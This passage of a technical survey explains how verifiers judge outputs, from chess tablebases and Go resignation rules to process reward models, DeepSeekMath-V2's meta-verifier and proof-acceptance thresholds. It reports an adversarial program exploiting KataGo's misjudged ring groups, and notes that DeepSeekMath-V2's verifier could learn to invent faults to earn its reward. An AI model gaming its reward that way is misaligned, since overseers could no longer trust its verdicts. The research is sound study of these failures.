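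| Position | Best play | Could White ever give mate? | Could Black ever give mate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose position | Draw | Yes | Yes |
| Two kings and locked pawns | Draw | No | No |
| White king and rook against king | White wins | Yes | No |

A position that is unwinnable for both players is certainly drawn, but in most drawn positions either player could still win with the opponent's help. A position can also be unwinnable for only one player. CHA-Solver's documentation shows a game in which White lost on time behind a locked wall of pawns. Black could never have given mate, so the game should have been a draw. White could still have given mate with Black's help, so Black would rightly have lost if Black's time had run out instead.

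The two questions also differ in difficulty, because a helpmate is a single line of play, while a forced win needs an answer to every defence. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the helpmate question, on boards of any size, is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Earlier work had shown that the forced-win question, with no limit on the number of moves, is EXPTIME-complete, so any method must take exponential time in the worst case. These results describe how difficulty grows with board size, so they don't conflict with Ambrona's fast program for the ordinary board.

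### Checking evaluators against endgame tablebases

A chess tablebase stores the exact result under best play for every position with a given small set of pieces. Builders usually work backwards from all the checkmates, marking each position from which a player can force a win. The positions left unmarked at the end are draws. Because this method doesn't work backwards from drawn positions, the builder must process the whole set before being sure that any one position is a draw.

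Complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Lichess also describes a partial eight-piece tablebase and gives a position from a real game that was drawn even though the tablebase shows a win for White. The win is hard to find even with an engine's help, so the result of a game between strong players is not a reliable label for the position.

Tablebases are exact, so they can serve as an answer key for evaluators. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested a 2021 version of Leela on every three- and four-piece ending position in which a wrong move could change the result. It counted a mistake whenever Leela turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives the results for the stronger of the two networks tested.

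| Ending | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Even without search, the network made mistakes in less than 0.5% of positions in each of these endings, but in queen against rook it did worse on draws. The queen usually wins this ending, and only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws. The network made mistakes in 2.01% of those draws, compared with about 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also found more mistakes at distances from mate that are rare in the ending. Networks seem to learn common situations better than rare ones, and draws are rare in many endings with a large material advantage.

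These figures count bad moves, so they don't directly measure how often the network scores a drawn position as won. It did make that error in one of the individual cases, where two king moves kept a win and a third led to a draw. On a scale where 1 is a certain win, the value network gave 0.91 to the position after the drawing move and 0.85 to the position after the better-scored winning move. The search ranked the drawing move highest until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

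In another case, search made the decision worse. The policy network alone ranked the winning pawn move first, but with up to 1,600 simulations Leela chose a king move that only drew, because the value network scored it too highly. The search returned to the pawn move after about 2,700 simulations. A small search averages the value network's errors into the move scores, and only a much deeper search reaches positions clear enough to correct them.

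### Setting a threshold for resignation

Playing out a lost game wastes time, which matters when a program trains on millions of games against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained without human games, therefore resigned when it was losing badly. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how the program decided when to resign.

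1. After each search, the program compares two scores with a threshold, one for the current position and one for the best move. If both are below the threshold, it resigns.
2. In 10% of the training games, resignation is off and the players continue to the end.
3. Those games show how often a player who would have resigned went on to win. The program adjusts the threshold automatically to keep the share of such wrongful resignations below 5%.

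AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each round of training, and resignation was disabled in about 2,500 of them. Suppose scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and a player would normally resign when its score falls below −0.9. If that happens in 2,000 of these games and the player still wins 60, the share of wrongful resignations is 3%, which is within the 5% limit. If a threshold of −0.8 applies to 2,300 games and the player wins 138, the share is 6%, and the threshold has to be lowered.

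This procedure needs no theory of which positions are lost, and it adapts as the program improves. Playing out only a tenth of the games preserves most of the saving. But the 5% is an average over all games, so wrongful resignations could be concentrated in one unusual type of position, where nearly every resignation would be a mistake.

The games also measure whether the losing player could win against a copy of the same program. If both copies overlook a winning move, the player who should have found it loses, and the game counts as a correct resignation. Playing more self-play games can't correct this error because both players share it.

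### Go positions that strong programs misjudge

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, made errors of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to look for weaknesses in it. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo, at settings where KataGo plays far better than any person. Amateurs could beat their program, which was not good at Go in general.

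In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then slowly surrounded it. KataGo's evaluator rated the ring as safe and the game as won until just before the capture. A strong human player learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-made positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: this one, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. The defended programs could stop the attacks they had trained against, but new attackers trained against each program won more than three quarters of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks again involved rings of stones.

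The repairs had apparently taught the networks to recognise particular examples without fixing the general misjudgement. Testing a program on known failures can show whether an old bug has returned, but a program that passes may still misjudge a slightly different ring.

### Dead ends in planning

In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches a goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a worker can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner can never leave it. If every box must reach a target square and the corner isn't one, the puzzle is lost, even though the worker may have thousands of moves left.

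A dead end is closer to an unwinnable chess position than to a drawn one, because the planner chooses every action and faces no opponent. A common test for dead ends resembles Ambrona's static test. It solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions never use anything up or undo what earlier actions achieved. If the goal can't be reached even in this version, the real state is a dead end. The test never labels a solvable state a dead end, but it misses some dead ends. For example, a truck with one litre of fuel can drive any distance in the easier version, because driving doesn't use up the fuel.

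Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, described a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate is an invariant, a set of states that includes the starting state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a locked room whose only key is inside. The set contains every state in which the robot is outside, the key is inside and the door is locked. The robot can't enter because the door is locked, can't pick up the key because it is in another room, and can't unlock the door without the key. No action changes any of these three facts, so no plan exists. If the robot can be in any of 20 other rooms and can leave each of 10 other objects in any of them, the set contains more than 10^14 states, but the checker only has to consider each type of action once.

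The hard part is finding a suitable set and describing it so that the three checks are quick. Some unsolvable problems may have no short description of this kind. The certificate also covers only the actions in the model, so it would not apply if a person had a spare key or a robot was strong enough to break the door.

### Dead ends in medical data

Hospitals have no complete list of the available actions or their effects. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) defined a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, they tried to identify these states from the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

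Two networks score each treatment separately. The first learns from a penalty of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its score for a treatment approaches −1 when death is certain even with the best later care. The second learns from a reward of 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so its score approaches 0 when recovery is impossible. A state is suspicious if both networks score every available treatment poorly. Requiring both poor scores reduces the chance that an error in one network wrongly flags a patient's state, although both networks learn from the same records and could share an error.

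The researchers also derived a rule for avoiding dangerous treatments. If a treatment leads to a dead end with a probability of at least 80%, a decision policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. If the treatment makes a dead end certain, the policy should never choose it. The rule only identifies treatments to avoid, which is a more modest task than finding the best one when data are limited.

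The networks raised warnings more often for patients who later died than for those who survived. This is evidence that the scores reflect risk, but it can't show that any patient was beyond help. A patient is beyond help only if every possible treatment would fail, and the records contain only the treatments that doctors chose. If doctors never tried a combination of drugs on patients in a certain condition, the network's score for it is a guess based on other cases.

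AlphaGo Zero's designers could test their resignation threshold by playing on after the score had crossed it. The equivalent test in a hospital is to continue treatment after a warning. If staff reduced treatment because of the warning, more of those patients would die, and the records would seem to confirm the network's predictions. These scores are therefore much better suited to prompting an early review of a patient's treatment than to deciding when to stop it.

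### Detecting failure in robots

A robot that has dropped a cup may be able to pick it up again, unless the cup has broken. A useful failure detector has to distinguish recoverable failures from permanent ones, usually using camera images and sometimes before the damage happens. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers for robots and compares them by availability and credibility. Availability covers how few resources verdicts require and how early and often they arrive. Credibility is how much can be inferred about the actual task from a high score.

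In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object and test whether the cup is on the shelf at the end, but on a real robot it has to infer the result from imperfect sensors. A check of the final state also comes too late to prevent an accident, and it doesn't distinguish a robot that placed the cup gently from one that nearly dropped it.

One alternative is to score the robot's whole movement against a written requirement. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. The score is 0.25 minus the gripper's distance from the table in metres when it closes, so closing at 0.1 metres scores 0.15, and closing at 0.3 metres scores −0.05, which is a failure. If a model can predict the movement, the program can compute the score in advance and stop the robot in time.

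The prediction may be wrong, so some systems use conformal prediction, which adds a safety allowance based on past errors. Suppose engineers record how far the model overestimated the margin in each of 99 earlier runs, and the 95th smallest error is 0.04 metres. If the next run is comparable to the earlier ones, the model has at most a 5% chance of overestimating the margin by more than 0.04 metres. The system would accept a predicted margin of 0.05 metres but reject one of 0.03. The 5% limit no longer holds if the robot moves to a kitchen with different lighting or starts to handle heavier objects.

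Wan and colleagues divide the verifiers into four groups according to the source of the judgement.

| Source of the judgement | Availability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Costly and infrequent | People can be subjective or inconsistent |
| Written rules and proofs | Cheap once the program knows the state | The rules or measurements may not match the task |
| A trained model | Cheap and frequent | The model may fail outside its training data |
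| The robot's own model | Almost free | Uncertainty about an action is only indirect evidence of failure |

They conclude that credibility falls as availability rises. This judgement compares the groups as a whole, using studies with different robots and tasks, so some automatic verdicts may still be better than some human ones. The last row deserves the most caution, because a robot's model can be uncertain about a harmless choice between two good grips and confident in an unfamiliar situation where it is about to fail.

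Many systems use a detector that needs little compute to decide when to ask a person for help. With ThriftyDAgger, a robot asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, within a limit on how much human time it may use. With HG-DAgger, people first take over a vehicle whenever they think it is unsafe, and the model's uncertainty at those moments is used to set a threshold for later warnings. If those people tended to step in late, the warnings would probably come late too.

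Testing on real robots is slow, so some researchers judge generated videos of what a robot would do. This adds another source of error, because a video may show success where the real robot would fail. Wan and colleagues describe projects in which people check whether a generated video ends with the same result as a real attempt. When no real attempt exists, the reviewer has to decide from the video alone whether, for example, a cup would have stayed on a shelf.

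## Training a verifier for written reasoning

A written solution gives a verifier more to judge than a final answer does, because each step should follow from the ones before it. Ordinary programs can't check this in mathematical prose, so developers train language models to do it. The developers have to decide what the training labels should mark as wrong, and whether the verifier should return only a score or also explain its verdict. Either way, the verdict is an estimate, like a chess network's score for a position.

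### Labels for answers and labels for steps

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, but the same method would incorrectly turn 16/65 into 1/5. An outcome verifier is trained on labels based only on the final answer, so this solution would count as correct in its training data. A process verifier is trained on a label for each step, and the crossing-out step would be labeled wrong.

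*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of verifier. An outcome verifier uses the problem and the whole solution to estimate the probability that the final answer is right. A process verifier uses the problem and the solution up to a given step to estimate the probability that this step is right.

Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can generate them from an answer key. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used them to train verifiers based on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The system wrote many solutions to each school-level problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

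*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of label by training small verifiers on identical sets of solutions. A large process verifier replaced human labellers. One group of small verifiers learned from the large verifier's judgement of each step, another from its judgement of the whole solution, and a third from the answer key. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

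Whole-solution labels from the large verifier also worked noticeably better than labels from the answer key, which count a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues note that their problem set, MATH, arguably overstates this weakness of answer keys, so the advantage may be smaller where such solutions are rare.

A process verifier must combine its step scores into one verdict on the whole solution. If it multiplies them, 20 steps that each score 0.98 give a product of about 0.67, so long solutions score low even when no step looks doubtful. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, but a single misjudged step can then cause a correct solution to be rejected.

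### Step labels from sampled continuations

Labelling steps by hand is expensive and requires skilled people, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) points out. The usual substitute is to have a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and compare each final answer with the answer key. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, so 6 out of 8 gives 0.75. Its "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (2024) instead labels a step correct if the number of successes exceeds a threshold.

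This is lookahead, but it happens only during training. The trained verifier scores a step without writing any continuations, much as the ChessBench network estimates the result of a Stockfish search without running one.

Labelling training data can take a lot of computation. A 16-step solution with 8 continuations per step requires 128 continuations. If the final answer is known to be wrong, a program can search for the first wrong step by repeatedly halving the range. It tests the middle step, then moves to the later half if any continuations succeed and the earlier half if none do. This takes four tests, or 32 continuations. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), a process verifier only needs to learn where the first error is, so the program labels all earlier steps correct and all later ones incorrect.

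With so few continuations, luck affects the labels. If a step's true success rate is 75%, eight continuations produce a label of 0.5 or less about 11% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the label as a count, such as 6 successes in 8 attempts, instead of as the true success rate. A count of 600 in 800 gives the same ratio but is much stronger evidence that the true rate is near 75%.

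A second problem is that the labels measure how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. More continuations can't fix this. The model may correct a mistake or make another that cancels it out. It may also fail to finish a hard problem after a good step. The table shows what happens with eight continuations.

| Step | Success rate of continuations | Average soft label | Chance of a hard label of 1 |
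|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy problem | 75% | 0.75 | almost 100% |
| Correct, hard problem | 5% | 0.05 | 34% |
| Wrong, but the model sometimes recovers | 20% | 0.20 | 83% |

With both kinds of label, the wrong step tends to score higher than the correct step in the hard problem. Sampling more continuations makes the soft labels more precise without changing their order, and makes it almost certain that the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives formulas that show how the labels depend on the sampling model. A better model recovers from more mistakes, so using one can raise the labels of wrong steps as well as correct ones.

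### Scores and written critiques

A verifier that only outputs scores is fast enough to rank hundreds of solutions, because it can read each solution once and return a number for every step. But a score of 0.3 comes with no explanation of the error that a person or program could check.

Other verifiers write a critique before giving a verdict. A 2,000-token critique takes far more time than a single score because the model generates the tokens one after another. But writing it lets the verifier redo a calculation or test a claim on a small case, and it gives the reader a specific objection to examine. The objection can be false, though, and a fluent critique may make a wrong verdict more convincing.

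*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which verifiers that output scores did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. The scoring verifiers typically failed on problems harder than those in MATH and GSM8K, the school-level set that Cobbe and colleagues used. One likely reason is that these verifiers had learned what correct solutions to those problems look like, which helps less when the mathematics is unfamiliar. The models compared are now old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

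Some verifiers fall between the two. *BioPRM* (2026) describes a verifier for biology protocols that judges every step, names the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. An error type takes less work to produce than a critique and still gives a researcher a rough idea of what to look for.

Critique-writing verifiers may also need fewer step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a verifier only for correctly predicting whether a solution's final answer is right. The verifier reasons in writing before it predicts, and checking the steps carefully tends to improve its predictions, so the reward also improves its judgement of steps. This works less well when the outcome doesn't depend on the steps. In the 16/64 example, a verifier would lose its reward if it objected to the crossing-out and so predicted that the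 answer was wrong.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a reference, so it can't be labeled correct or incorrect that way. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that writes critiques of such proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap scores 0. A proof may cite a theorem from a paper only if it also proves that theorem.

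The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and predicts the score. Its reward in training was at first

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|),

where "format" is 1 if the response contains both a list of faults and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the experts scored a proof 0 and the verifier predicts 0.5, it earns 0.5. The formula rewards caution to some extent, because a verifier that always predicts 0.5 never earns less than half the maximum.

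A more serious weakness is that the formula does not depend on whether the listed faults are real. For example, suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. If the verifier misses this, objects to a correct lemma instead and also gives the proof 0, it earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues saw that this could teach the verifier to invent faults.

They therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's critique. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, then assesses whether the faults named in the critique exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. Mathematicians scored critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1 to provide the training data. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier could earn nothing for a correct score if it had invented a fault to justify it. The final verifier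 learned both to evaluate proofs and to check critiques.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out validation proofs, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures and had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the gain may reflect critiques that it scores higher but that are no more accurate. Because the predicted scores were no more accurate, this stage seems to have improved the reasons for the verdicts more than the verdicts, though better reasons still help someone who has to repair a proof.

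As the proofs became harder, labelling them by hand took longer. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human labels with an automatic procedure.

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes several assessments, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score found, the proof gets that score. If no critique reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. In unclear cases, the proof goes to a human expert or out of the dataset.

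Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but do not give an error rate. The procedure guards better against invented faults than against missed ones, because the meta-verifier examines only the faults listed in a critique. If the same error is missing from every critique, the faulty proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

The verifier also supplied rewards for training a proof writer, which had to assess its own proof. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. The reward is 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose faults the writer accurately identifies, and 0 for a worthless proof that the writer rates as perfect.

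For the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 critiques. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

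These grades are stronger evidence than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 because people outside the training loop assigned them. But they measure the whole system and don't show how many faulty proofs the verifier would accept in ordinary use. In a separate comparison on 91 school competition problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier did the grading, which favors a model trained to satisfy that verifier.

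### Writing out each step of a research proof

Research proofs are harder to check than competition proofs because they rely on specialised theorems and leave out more detail. A model reading such a proof may accept a false claim because the surrounding text sounds competent. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tries to prevent this by making the verifier expand each step instead of only looking for mistakes.

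The verifier splits the proof into steps and marks each one "open". It then writes a more detailed derivation of each step, distinguishing facts established earlier in the proof, theorems from outside sources and routine background. For every outside theorem, it must give a proof or a precise source and confirm that the theorem's conditions hold. It marks a step "verified" only when the derivation is complete. It marks a step "flawed" only if it can point to a specific error, which it must then re-examine.

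The verifier accepts the proof if it verifies every step, and rejects it if the second look confirms a flaw. It also rejects the proof after five further attempts without progress, but this rejection is inconclusive because it only means that the verifier couldn't complete the argument.

Sun tested the method on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research questions posed by mathematicians. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. To get credit for rejecting an invalid proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

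| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, expanding each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Expanding each step caught all ten invalid proofs, including one that the other three methods repeatedly accepted. But it did no better overall than reading one sentence at a time, which accepted one more valid proof and one more invalid one. Rejecting ten out of ten is compatible with a false accept rate of up to 26%, even if the proofs were a random sample.

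The three valid proofs the verifier rejected relied on conventions that experts leave unstated. In two of them, the problem described a matrix as positive semi-definite, which allows zeros on its diagonal, and the proof divided by the diagonal entries. Specialists assume these entries are positive for this type of matrix, but the verifier applied the literal definition. This is a false reject if the claim includes the convention, but otherwise the written proof has a real gap.

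Some of the models may also have seen discussions of these problems. Sun discarded and repeated any run with a reference to First Proof in its logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or significant gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from First Proof material on the internet, but a good prompt may be enough. A test on 21 public proofs can't show which explanation is right.

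### Learning checks in the form of code

Each critique requires a long model response. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead uses a language model to write a few short Python checks in advance. These checks rarely prove that an answer is right, but they can catch some errors. For example, answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a check can reject 3/7 without solving the problem. Another check can test whether the stated answer agrees with the last line of working.

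The method starts with model answers labelled correct or incorrect. A language model writes several sets of checks, and a program measures how well each set predicts the labels. The model then uses answers that the most promising set wrongly accepted or rejected to write up to three revised versions of that set. After 20 rounds, the program keeps the set that predicts best, or a smaller one if it predicts about as well. The final sets contained one to six checks.

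Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 100 and is low if either is low. The table shows the checks written by GPT-5.4. The last column shows the results of applying the same checks to answers from a different model.

| Benchmark | First version | After search | Different answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
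| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software tools) | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The "after search" figures are probably too favourable, because they come from the same labelled answers that guided the search and show the best run after tuning. The last column is a fairer test. Most of the improvement remains there on AIME and LiveCodeBench, but on ComplexFuncBench the searched checks did no better on the new answers than the first version did. The second model also answered problems from the same benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how the checks would perform on a new type of problem.

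The results also depend on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks reached 96.4 on ComplexFuncBench and 81.5 on IFBench, while the search brought no improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5 on LiveCodeBench. A language model also extracts the information the checks use, such as the final answer or the equations. The Python code always gives the same verdict for the same input, but an extraction error can still make that verdict wrong.

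The checks can help a model correct itself before it answers. When GPT-4.1 could run them on a draft, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, where a failed check often makes the fix obvious. On ComplexFuncBench, the gain was only 1.6 percentage points.

Some checks don't have to be learned. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives checks on each step from the declared input and output types of the operations a program uses. Such a check can be exhaustive for the structure it covers, but it applies only where the steps are formal operations, which excludes most written arguments.

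### How many examples a verifier needs

*On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies this question mathematically. In its simplest case, the learner has a finite list *H* of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner receives random solutions, each labelled correct or marked at its first wrong step, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels.

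A candidate that errs on at least a share *ε* of solutions agrees with *m* random examples with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*. The probability that any such candidate survives is therefore at most |*H*| × (1 − *ε*)^*m*, where |*H*| is the number of candidates. This is no more than *δ* if

*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

For one candidate, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 300 examples, the same as the rule of three for software tests. For a million candidates, it gives about 1,700. Choosing among many candidates requires relatively few extra examples because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of |*H*|.

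However, this guarantee covers only solutions that resemble the training examples. If the verifier rejects a step and a model keeps rewriting it until the verifier accepts, the final version may be unlike anything in the training data. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, where the verifier must reject every faulty solution to most problems, however it was produced.

If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the formula above still gives a sufficient number of training problems. Any other solution must depart from the correct ones at some step, so the learner can mark every possible first departure as wrong, provided the number of possible steps is finite. But such a verifier also rejects any valid solution that was not listed as correct. If each problem has exactly one listed solution, the learner could write it by trying every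 possible next step until the verifier accepts one, so learning the verifier is equivalent to learning to write the solution.

Most problems have many correct solutions, and the learner may see only one for each. It can still avoid all false accepts by accepting a solution only when every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. The perfect verifier always fits the examples, so at least one of these candidates rejects any faulty solution. However, the number of examples needed may now grow in proportion to |*H*|. With a million candidates, the bound is about 690 million examples for a verifier that accepts at least 90% of correct solutions on 99% of problems, with 95% confidence.

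Some lists of candidate verifiers need this rate of growth. For example, a problem might have a million possible solutions, exactly one of them wrong, and the list might contain a million verifiers that each reject a different solution. Each correct example confirms only one solution, so the learner has to see a large share of the solutions before it can safely accept half of them.

Structure among the candidates can greatly reduce the number of examples the learner needs. If each candidate allows a different subset of 20 axioms, there are again about a million candidates. But the learner can allow only the axioms that have appeared in correct proofs, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms instead of the number of candidates.

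*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that solutions come from a fixed source and counts the verifier's mistakes instead. The verifier judges solutions one at a time and learns the right verdict after each. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidate verifiers, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes with a million candidates. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects, and each mistake may eliminate only one candidate.

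The researchers also give a bound for verifiers that may accept a wrong step a limited number of times.

| Wrong acceptances allowed | Maximum total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

In the example with one wrong solution among a million, the verifier accepts every solution until it makes a mistake, and that single wrong acceptance identifies the wrong solution.

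These results assume that the list contains a perfect verifier, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network that reads mathematical prose, so they don't predict how much data a system like DeepSeekMath-V2 needs. But they show that learning a verifier with no false accepts can take far more data than learning one with very few.

False accepts also do more harm than false rejects when a verifier guides a model step by step. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution correctly about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it succeeds about 98% of the time, provided that after every correct step it still has the same chance of getting the next one right. When an imperfect verifier accepts a wrong step, the error stays in the finished solution, whereas rejecting a correct step usually leads only to another try,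 or at worst an "I don't know".

The training examples should include the steps the model proposes after the verifier makes a mistake. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which wrongly rejecting a correct step makes the model much more likely to propose a particular bad one. Records of the model working with a perfect verifier almost never contain that bad step, so a verifier trained on them is unlikely to learn to reject it.

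## Setting the acceptance rule and measuring its errors

A trained verifier usually returns a score or a set of separate judgements, so someone has to decide which results count as acceptance. A stricter rule accepts fewer wrong outputs but rejects more correct ones.

### Calculating precision

Let *b* be the base rate (the share of outputs that were correct before any checking), *f* the false accept rate and *r* the false reject rate. Of all outputs, a share *b*(1 − *r*) is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* is wrong and accepted. Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is therefore

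precision = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by (1 − *r*)/*f*.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured how often several acceptance rules accepted wrong proofs and rejected correct ones. They entered a system built on NVIDIA's language model Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two specially trained versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. On a test set of 300 proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. A rule requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgements would have accepted 17.0% of the wrong proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones.

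Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 100 of them are correct.

| Rule | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 19 | 10 | 65% |
| 14 of 16 | 41 | 153 | 21% |

The looser rule accepts about 22 more correct proofs but also 143 more wrong ones. A false accept rate of 17% lets in many wrong proofs because it applies to 900 of them, while the verifier can find at most 100 correct ones.

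With the same error rates, precision changes a great deal with the base rate.

| Share of proofs that are correct | Precision, 16 of 16 | Precision, 14 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 65% | 21% |
| 50% | 94% | 70% |

These figures are only an illustration, because the 300 proofs were not a random sample. They came from a run on 30 practice problems and included all 25 proofs the system had accepted and 275 others. The sample overrepresented difficult proofs with high scores. A jury of three other language models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, labeled the proofs, and a proof counted as correct only if the jury gave it full marks.

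The false accept rate is also based on only two accepted proofs out of about 177 wrong ones, and its 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.7%. If the true rate were 2.7%, precision in the example with 100 correct proofs would be about 43% instead of 65%.

In the practice run, the jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 accepted proofs, so precision measured directly was 92%. That is much higher than 65%, either because more than a tenth of the system's proofs were correct or because most of its wrong proofs were easier to reject than those in the test set.

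### When a false accept ends the search

The best threshold depends on how harmful each error is. Suppose a proof has probability *p* of being correct, and a false accept is *C* times as harmful as a false reject. Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and rejecting has an expected harm of *p*. Accepting is therefore better only if *p* is above *C*/(*C* + 1), which is 50% if the errors are equally harmful and 90% if a false accept is nine times as harmful.

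In the Nemotron system, a false accept did much more harm than a false reject. The system wrote 384 proofs for each problem and then revised the best ones for up to seven more rounds. It stopped working on a problem at the end of any round in which it accepted a proof, even if that proof was wrong. A correct proof that the system rejected stayed in the pool, usually with a high average score, so the system could still revise it or submit it if time ran out. A false reject rate of 81.3% was acceptable here, but it would be unacceptable for a verifier that gave students their final marks.

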